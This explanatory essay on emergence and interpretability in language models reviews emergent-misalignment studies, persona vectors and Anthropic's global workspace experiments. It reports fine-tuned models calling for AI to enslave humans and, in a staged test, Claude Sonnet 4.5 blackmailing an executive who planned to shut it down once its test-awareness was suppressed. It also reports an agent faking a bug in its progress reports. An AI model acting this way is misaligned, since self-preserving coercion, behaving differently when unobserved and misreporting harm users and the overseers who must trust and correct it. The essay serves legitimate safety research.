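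Havlík also defends this view against Lu and colleagues (2024), who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning (the use of examples and instructions in the prompt), memory and knowledge of language. Havlík replies that the prompt is part of the input, and that neurons process an instruction the same way as any other text, so the whole network produces the response. This is a fair point about where the ability resides, but it doesn't answer Lu's practical argument that if one general skill improves predictably and underlies many "emergent" abilities, there are far fewer surprises to explain.

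The main problem with Havlík's position is that it counts nearly everything a network does as emergent, including its mistakes. He also goes too far when he says that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce from a detailed description of a network's neurons what it has generalised. Nanda and colleagues did something close to this for addition modulo 113, and their formula lets anyone work out the network's answers without running it. But they couldn't derive in advance that training would lead to circles, or to those five frequencies. Havlík's argument is therefore much stronger when applied to what training will produce than to a network that is already trained.

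### Which meaning leaves behaviour unexplained

An ability that appears suddenly isn't necessarily mysterious. The modular addition network improved abruptly on unseen sums, and people understand it better than almost any other network. Even an ability that develops gradually can be entirely opaque.

If an ability was unpredicted, people may have lacked only a forecast. Researchers could use a loss threshold or a fine-tuning experiment to make that forecast and still have no idea how the model adds. Calling an ability "not trained for" raises the question of where it came from. Addition might come from the sums scattered through the training text or from some more general skill.

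Of the meanings of emergence, only Bedau's weak emergence would leave behaviour permanently unexplained. If no shortcut exists, the full arithmetic is the only account of why the model gave an answer, and no person can follow billions of multiplications. To establish weak emergence, researchers would have to show that no shorter description exists, which is much harder than reporting that they haven't found one. The network that multiplies modulo 113 seemed to have none until Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent.

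Emergence in Krakauer's sense, by contrast, makes a system explainable, because a few high-level variables predict its behaviour. The law for how well models recall scholarly references is a modest example, since it predicts average quality from a model's size and a topic's popularity without tracing any weights. The circles in the addition network explain more, because they account for each individual answer. People who hope to understand language models therefore have reason to want the models' abilities to be emergent in Krakauer's sense, and to worry if they are emergent only in Bedau's.

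## Insecure code and the spread of bad behaviour

In February 2025, researchers reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code after they had fine-tuned it on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws. The result surprised even people in their own field. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe and extend this work in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*. They call the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with human values.

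The training set contained 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers didn't warn of the flaw. On new requests of the same kind, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers called for AI to enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored.

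Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled text. By this measure, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

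However, the researchers had chosen the eight questions because they brought out interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the model's answers were still normal, and an explanation has to account for those too.

### The control conditions

Betley and colleagues trained three other kinds of model for comparison. None of them showed similar broad misalignment.

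| Training data | Explanation that the result counts against |
|---|---|
| Secure code | Any further training on code has this effect |
| The same insecure code, requested by the user for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | Learning to write insecure code is enough |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | The model has only lost its habit of refusing |

The models in the last row complied with harmful requests but otherwise behaved fairly normally. The models trained on unrequested insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, but they gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

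The most informative control is the one in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, because the code is identical and only the request differs. The teacher gets the flawed code she asked for, but a customer who asks for a working program gets a hidden defect. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the training examples matters as well as their content.

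This control has not held up in every model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the insecure code. The models trained on code with no stated purpose gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. Nadaf found a small difference in the expected direction in the first training step, but it had no visible effect on the finished models' answers. The result doesn't overturn the one for GPT-4o, because insecure code affects Qwen2.5-14B only weakly.

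The training data doesn't have to be code, or even harmful. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, produced the effect in GPT-4o with incorrect advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields didn't produce it. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers after training on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, one of them aesthetic, at rates of 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of coherent answers. Any account that depends on malicious training examples is therefore incomplete.

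### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They trained each model on secure code and, separately, on insecure code, and measured the effect as the difference between the two. They did this with two random seeds per model. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The two that became misaligned both times had more than 200 billion weights each, and across all the models the effect tended to grow with size (r = 0.67).

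They also found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still normal. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the researchers could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would help, but their evidence came from one model with 32 billion weights.

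Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned, and stopping the training early could not prevent this without leaving much of the task unlearned. Schreiber and Goldstein note that medical advice overlaps with test questions about safety and harm, so part of this result may be the trained behaviour itself rather than its spread to new subjects.

### OpenAI's persona features

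To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the original model's activations for ordinary text. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and identified the ten features with the strongest effect.

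The most important feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", is active on ordinary text that quotes morally questionable characters. When they amplified it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain. When they subtracted it from the fine-tuned models, those models gave fewer misaligned answers. They limited the strength of these changes so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

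The feature also worked as a warning sign, since the rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, its activation had already risen noticeably, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

This feature did not account for everything the models did. Amplifying it led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors. Amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce those errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the mixture that any single feature produced. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise finds that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed. Wang and colleagues say their case was easy because they already knew which behaviour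 to look for and had prompts that brought it out.

They also found the misalignment easy to reverse. After 35 short training steps on secure code, 0.1 per cent of answers were misaligned, and after 35 on correct health advice, 0.5 per cent. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an equally quick recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, and the recovered model seemed immune to further bad advice. But the good answers in their training data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and so did the immunity. A similar mismatch could mislead other experiments of this kind, though this one was in Rao and colleagues' data, not OpenAI's.

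### A direction shared by different models

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction without an autoencoder. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines their method, which takes the difference between average activations to get a "misalignment direction". Adding this direction makes a model more misaligned, and removing it makes the model less so. Soligo and colleagues extracted directions from models trained on different datasets and found that the cosine similarities between them were mostly above 0.8. Unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular, so this was strong evidence that the models had changed in a similar way.

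Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data:

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

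The directions are similar when the training examples are written as ordinary conversation. But the direction from insecure code, the dataset that started this research, has almost nothing in common with the one from medical advice.

An intervention confirmed this. Of the answers from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, 4.48 per cent were misaligned, and removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent. Removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised its rate to 15.28 per cent. One family of datasets therefore shares a direction, but that direction does not control bad behaviour in general. Models that share a direction may still use different components to produce it, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) treats the role of particular attention heads as a separate question.

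### Anthropic's persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, started from the trait instead of the misaligned model. *Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models* (2025) describes their procedure. They ask a model the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one that calls for a trait such as sycophancy and one that calls for its opposite. They keep the answers that clearly show or lack the trait, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a persona vector for each layer. They can then measure how far a model's activations extend along that vector, or add and subtract it while the model runs.

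Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along such vectors, and they offered this as an explanation of emergent misalignment. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that training on examples of a trait raised the trait's rate from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. Subtracting the trait's vector from the original models kept every trait below 6 per cent, but in one case the coherence of the answers fell to 40 per cent.

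The other technique in that study is preventative steering, which adds the trait's vector during fine-tuning so that training is less likely to build the trait into the weights. It left coherence intact but only partly suppressed the trait. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which doing the opposite, steering away from a persona direction during training, raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They suggest that training compensated for the subtraction, but they ran each condition only once.

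*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure could not extract some traits at all. It recommends thinking of persona vectors as a map of what training has encouraged or resisted rather than as a set of sliders.

### Why a general trait may fit the data more simply

The leading hypothesis is that fine-tuning strengthens a general trait because this is a simpler way to fit the training examples than learning a narrow rule. In learning to predict text by many kinds of author, a model also learns to represent what sort of person is writing. An author who plants flaws in code may well be harmful in other ways. Fine-tuning on such code can therefore fit the examples by strengthening a trait the model already represents, which then affects its answers on every subject.

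A calculation with invented numbers makes the argument clearer. Suppose a model allows for three kinds of author and updates their probabilities after seeing five pieces of insecure code that no one had requested:

| Kind of author | Probability at the start | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful in everything | 0.989 | 0.05 | Below 0.0001 |
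| Harmful in everything | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Harmful only in code | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

The examples make the careful author very unlikely. The other two would be equally likely to write them, so the generally harmful author remains ten times as probable as the narrow one, as at the start. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three authors would have supplied it and the probabilities would not have changed. Betley and colleagues found this pattern with their legitimate-purpose control. However, training adjusts weights and does not perform this calculation. The calculation also predicts a far more complete change of character than a misalignment rate of 6 or 20 per cent.

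A second paper by Soligo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. As *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) summarises it, a narrow solution exists, but models learned it only when the researchers added a penalty that discouraged other changes in the models' output. The general solution was also more stable and more efficient. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule in search of a solution that fitted the examples equally well with less misalignment. They did not find a convincing one, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

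Other evidence suggests that the trait exists before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for bad answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds vectors for traits such as "evil" during the original training on text, and these vectors change mostly early in that training.

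Nadaf looked for the trait in a model that had not yet been fine-tuned for misalignment. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activation gave a small set of directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

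This is the most direct evidence for a trait that exists in advance, but it comes from one author and one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Nadaf can't say whether the intervention removed a tendency toward misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

An experiment without fine-tuning supports the idea that the supposed author matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same harmful text into a model's prompt in two forms. About a third of the model's scored answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the text appeared as examples of an assistant's answers, compared with about 1 per cent when it appeared as documents.

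### Evidence against a change of character

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models misbehave more on questions that resemble their training data, whereas a model that had simply acquired a bad character should misbehave across the board. They recorded the original model's activations for 822 questions and measured how far each was from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, the questions nearest the training data drew the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

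The form of the examples also changed the rate of misaligned answers considerably. When bad medical advice was rewritten as code, or insecure code as advice, the code versions cut the rate by about half on average. Betley and colleagues had already noticed that misaligned answers became more common when they asked for replies in a code format.

To compare this with a real change of persona, Li and colleagues instructed ordinary models to be evil. Averaged over four models, distance from the training data then had almost no correlation with how harmful the answers were. They argue that this refutes the persona explanation, but the models differed widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the instructed model and −0.65 for the fine-tuned one, while in Gemma the correlation for the instructed model was strongly positive. The results are evidence against a uniform switch to an evil persona,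 but they are compatible with a trait that some questions activate more than others.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a different limit. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but much less between types of task. A model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject was also a bad tutor in others, but was less often a bad critic. This looks more like bad behaviour tied to a particular role than a general tendency to behave badly.

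*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival account, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour developers had trained into the model. Schreiber and Goldstein's results give it some support, because the models that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a model with no such training, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

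### Prediction and control without a derivation

Researchers can use a direction in activation space to detect misalignment, sometimes before it shows in a model's answers, and to increase or reduce it. They could do this without having predicted the behaviour, which they discovered by accident. But this does not explain how the training examples and the original weights led the direction to influence so many answers.

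Li and colleagues narrowed part of this gap by using only activations from before fine-tuning to rank questions by risk. However, they chose the layer with the best correlation after seeing the results. A ranking also doesn't show whether fine-tuning will cause any misalignment at all, and the average rate of misalignment differed widely between datasets and models.

Small changes to a question show that the predictions are incomplete. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, its average harmfulness score could vary by more than 50 points out of 100. The misalignment direction predicted these changes fairly well in one model (a correlation of 0.69) but not at all in another (−0.06). A new direction, fitted to harmfulness scores from other questions, did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

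The link from activations back to weights is weaker still. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned, 36 per cent of the misalignment disappeared, compared with 100 per cent when they were removed throughout training. Blocking weight updates along the same directions during training made no difference, with misalignment rates of 26.6 and 26.7 per cent. Only 0.3 per cent of the total weight change lay along these directions. Nadaf also tried to edit the directions out of the finished weights, but about 97 per cent of the persona signal reappeared in the space the edit was meant to clear. All the edits used the same method of translating directions in activations into changes in weights, and another method might work, though nobody has found one yet.

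## Evidence for a shared workspace of reportable concepts

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small part of the activity in Claude works as a common store of concepts. The model can put these concepts into words, and many of its processes can use them. Most of its computation, they argued, happens outside this store.

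The idea of a shared workspace comes from global workspace theory, a theory of the brain that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes, such as vision and motor control, that run separately and without awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, summarise it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. In their version, neurons with long-range connections broadcast the information, the workspace holds very little at a time, and information enters it abruptly, a process they call ignition.

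### From derivatives to a list of words

To find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, Gurnee and his co-authors calculate how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says. Let h be the vector in the residual stream at some layer and token position. Changing h slightly alters the final vectors at that position and every later one. A table of derivatives, known as a Jacobian, describes this effect, but it differs from prompt to prompt. The researchers average it over positions in a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix J per layer. They then use J as a substitute for all the layers that follow:

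token probabilities = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. This "Jacobian lens", or J-lens, ranks the tokens that h tends, on average over many contexts, to make the model say now or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies U to h without J, and works less well in earlier layers, where the model encodes concepts differently.

Each row of the product UJ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token, such as "spider". The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so weighted sums of these directions can generally produce any vector. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k directions, with no negative weights. They usually set k no higher than 25.

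In a plane with three such directions, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the J-space for k = 1 would be three rays from the origin. The point on these rays nearest to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), so the activation's J-space part is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). With k = 2, the whole activation would be in the J-space. The split therefore depends on k, and the researchers admit that their choice of k is somewhat arbitrary. In the real model, the J-space part accounts for at most about 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

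Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main ones also use Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers number the layers from 0 to 100 regardless of the model's actual depth. They place the workspace between about layer 38 and about layer 92. Before that range the lens returns mostly noise, and after it the lens mainly shows the next token.

### Swapping one concept for another

The researchers' main intervention swaps two concepts. If an activation contains a lot of the "soccer" direction and little of the "rugby" direction, they swap the two amounts and leave everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

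This alone proves little, because the researchers had picked the directions for their effect on the model's words. They therefore also measured each concept by averaging the activations just before the model responded to a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts. Only 6 to 7 per cent of the resulting vector's variance was in the J-space. They scaled the J-space part and the remainder to the same strength and swapped each separately.

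A similar test used questions with an unstated middle step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: the new item is among the five likeliest answers | Two-step question: the answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
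| J-space part of the separately measured concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its normal value | 0% | 6% |

The remainder contains most of what the model represents about the concept, yet it hardly affects these answers. The last row suggests that much of its small effect comes from later layers using it to write the concept back into the J-space. The researchers also considered whether the "spider" direction might simply contain part of the "8" direction. If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should work at the same depth, but the animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier.

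A workspace should also make one representation available to many processes. To test this, the researchers made the same swap in different questions. After they exchanged France for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They also tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer changed to match the swap in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of the 48 for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens. The evidence that many processes can use the same representation is therefore good for countries and much weaker for concepts in general.

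People can also choose, within limits, what to hold in mind. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". However, merely mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. A concept appeared less often when described as irrelevant than when only mentioned, which is better evidence of control.

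### Tasks that go on without the J-space

Gurnee and his co-authors gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, without naming the language, and replaced the language's direction with another's. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The results were similar for all eight passages. However, the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still draw on the unaltered Spanish in the passage when it continued the text.

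A second experiment used line lengths. When the model only had to continue a passage and break its lines in the right places, no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". After they swapped counts in the forties for counts in the sixties, it answered "65", and when asked only for the first letter of the count, it answered "S" instead of "F". The same swap had no effect on line breaks, but this adds little, because the J-space contained no count to swap during that task. The absence of numbers is more informative, since the model was still breaking lines correctly. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found a count of line length on a curve in six dimensions.

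The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for tokens the model was likely to output next. In the strongest version, which covered the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while most predictions of ordinary text changed much less. Across 14 tasks, the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and finding answers in a given text. On translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and trivia questions, it scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, as one would expect if written steps can replace steps held in the J-space.

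Any damage to a model might hurt its performance more on harder tasks, so the swaps are better evidence than the removals. The swaps produce a particular new answer, not just a worse one.

Anthropic's public summary claims more than these results support. It states that without the J-space Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions", and lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The drop on trivia questions doesn't fit that description. The researchers also suggest that a task could be defined as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether an arbitrary task will need it.

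### Which features of a workspace the model has

Gurnee and his co-authors found that about 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once. Several directions can express the same idea, so they also had the model read lists of unrelated words. About six of the words were present at any time across the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items.

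MLPs in the workspace layers also amplify these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copies them between positions especially well. To test these heads, the researchers added a concept such as "lightning" to the activations at the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought. The model named the concept in 54 per cent of trials. When they switched off 1 per cent of the heads in the workspace layers, chosen for how well they copy J-space content, this fell to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower the rate.

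To test for ignition, the researchers blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other, even when the two were blended equally. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for such a test after seeing an early draft, and they think the result points towards a system with limited capacity. But activations outside the J-space also switch sharply, only slightly later and less cleanly, and Janiak and colleagues had already found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models, so the switch may be a general property of those layers.

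Other features of the theory are missing or unproven. The researchers did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialist modules. Information passes through the model's layers once per token, whereas the brain's workspace depends on loops that keep a thought active. The model can make up for this only by writing tokens and reading them back. Dehaene and Naccache add that the model has no dedicated workspace units, since the same neurons also carry everything else. Competition for entry is only partial. Two concepts shared a token about as often as expected by chance, but a concept and the answer to a sum did so only 9 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent expected by chance. Nobody has yet identified the mechanism that puts a concept into the J-space.

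### Whether the method finds what it looks for

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. Their theory inspired the work and their questions led to some of the experiments, so they know the subject well but are hardly neutral. Anthropic also published comments from Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, and from Neel Nanda. Nanda's comments include an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model.

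Two experiments partly answer the objection that the workspace is only the model's vocabulary. The objection is that everything a language model does ends in tokens, so directions chosen for their effect on tokens are bound to matter for many tasks. The swaps of the remainder show that other directions representing the same concept have much less effect. The line-length experiment shows that the model can use a count to choose its next token without representing the count as a word.

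However, the experiments can't show that the workspace contains only concepts with names, because the lens detects only those. It can't properly represent even some named concepts, such as "photosynthesis" or "Tchaikovsky", because their names take more than one token. When the researchers derived directions for longer words by another method, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The workspace therefore extends beyond the J-space, and nobody knows how far. If it also held spatial layouts or images, the lens would miss them.

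### Access is not experience

These results concern which information the model can report and use. They do not establish that it experiences anything, and Gurnee and his co-authors take no position on whether it does. Dehaene and Naccache believe that to be conscious of something is to have it enter a global workspace, so for them the findings bear directly on consciousness. But they urge caution in comparing Claude with people, partly because it has no body and no lasting memory of events. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living brain or feedback loops could accept every measurement without concluding that the findings bear directly on consciousness.

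One experiment shows how little can be concluded from the model's reports about itself. When the researchers removed the most active J-lens directions from the first third of the workspace layers, Sonnet 4.5 described its "stream of consciousness" in flat, mechanical language. It used similar language when asked to imagine how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The J-space evidently helps the model write about experience, whether the subject is the model or a person.

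### What a workspace predicts

A list of features can show that a model represents Spanish, but not which of the model's answers will change if someone replaces Spanish with French. If the workspace account is right, the replacement will change answers that require the model to name the language or reason about it, but not routine continuation. The account therefore describes the model using a high-level variable, the current contents of the workspace, which the researchers found using derivatives and matrix multiplication. Some scientists use "emergence" to mean this kind of shorter description.

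In one arithmetic problem, changing the variable changes the model's likeliest answer as arithmetic predicts. As the model calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 makes the likeliest answer 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 makes it 133 (63 × 2 + 7). But swapping the 4 or the 17 has essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. If models often add this way, it would help explain why Haiku gave a mistaken account of its own method.

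The workspace's contents can also affect decisions. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". After researchers removed a set of directions for such words, the model called the situation a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

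The most unusual prediction is that if a model reasons with concepts it is ready to express, training it to respond differently when interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. The researchers interrupted unfinished tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained Haiku 4.5 only on the reflections that followed. They then tested it, without any such question, on transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score.

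The prediction came true, but researchers might have made the same one from a feature list and what they already knew about fine-tuning. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in general, so training on honest reflections might make it more honest in general. Removing the directions for "honest" and "ethical" could then undo the improvement whether or not those concepts belong to a workspace.

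## How an explanation of a network is tested

A test supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations would fail it, which is why training Claude on honest reflections gave the workspace account only weak support. Researchers test explanations of networks in four main ways: they predict activations on new inputs, change activations while the network runs, replace parts of the network with the explanation, and use the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. Each test is generally harder to pass than the one before.

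### Predicting activations

Goodfire tested its descriptions of neurons by using them to predict when the neurons would fire on new text. Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations.

Suppose a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this shows refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might have detected a dangerous subject, which could both affect the activations the probe reads and lead to the refusal by a separate route.

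*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Language models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy at reading a property is a poor guide to how much that property affects behaviour. Similarly, scientists can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Autoencoder features can also score well on prediction when the transformer has random weights and has learned nothing.

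### Changing activations

If a model refuses more often after researchers change its activations, the change caused the extra refusals, at least on the prompts they tried. Joshi and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show that the changed activations are "the" refusal mechanism, and that the effect may not carry over to new kinds of prompt.

A common mistake is to confuse a sufficient part with a necessary one. Suppose two attention heads each copy the right name to the end of a sentence, and either head alone is enough to produce the right answer. Inserting a different name into one head's output may change the answer, which could make that head look indispensable. The same head could also look useless, because switching it off may change nothing. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse an earlier recommendation to run both experiments.

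The rest of a network can also react to an intervention. When researchers switch off attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies between inputs. Hu and colleagues compare this to a finding in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but finches with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so its effect overstates the region's own contribution.

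An intervention might also produce its effect through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions can do this and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Defenders of such interventions replied that their explanations still let them predict and control the network. Both could be right, because the critics were asking how the network works without intervention, and an explanation could be useful for prediction and control without describing that.

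### Replacing the network with the explanation

If certain components carry out a task, the network should still be able to do it when researchers disable everything else. Disabling the rest tests whether an explanation is faithful, and the explanation of the modular addition network passed a strict version of this test. A standard example for language models is completing sentences such as "Juana and Kristi went to the market, and Kristi gave a mango to", where the model should answer "Juana". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how the smallest GPT-2 does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads.

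They judged their circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. To check completeness, researchers switch off the same components in the circuit and in the whole model, and see whether both get worse by the same amount. In the simple case below, heads A and B can each copy the name alone, and head C only copies punctuation:

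| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No. Without A the whole model still answers, but the circuit can't | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes. B makes a difference once A is off |
| A, B and C | Yes | Yes | No. C never makes a difference |

Faithfulness alone would accept all three circuits, including the one that leaves out a backup.

Researchers use causal abstraction to test claims about what the parts of a network compute, not just which parts contribute to its output. They write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables and look for a map from the network's activations to those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables always has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

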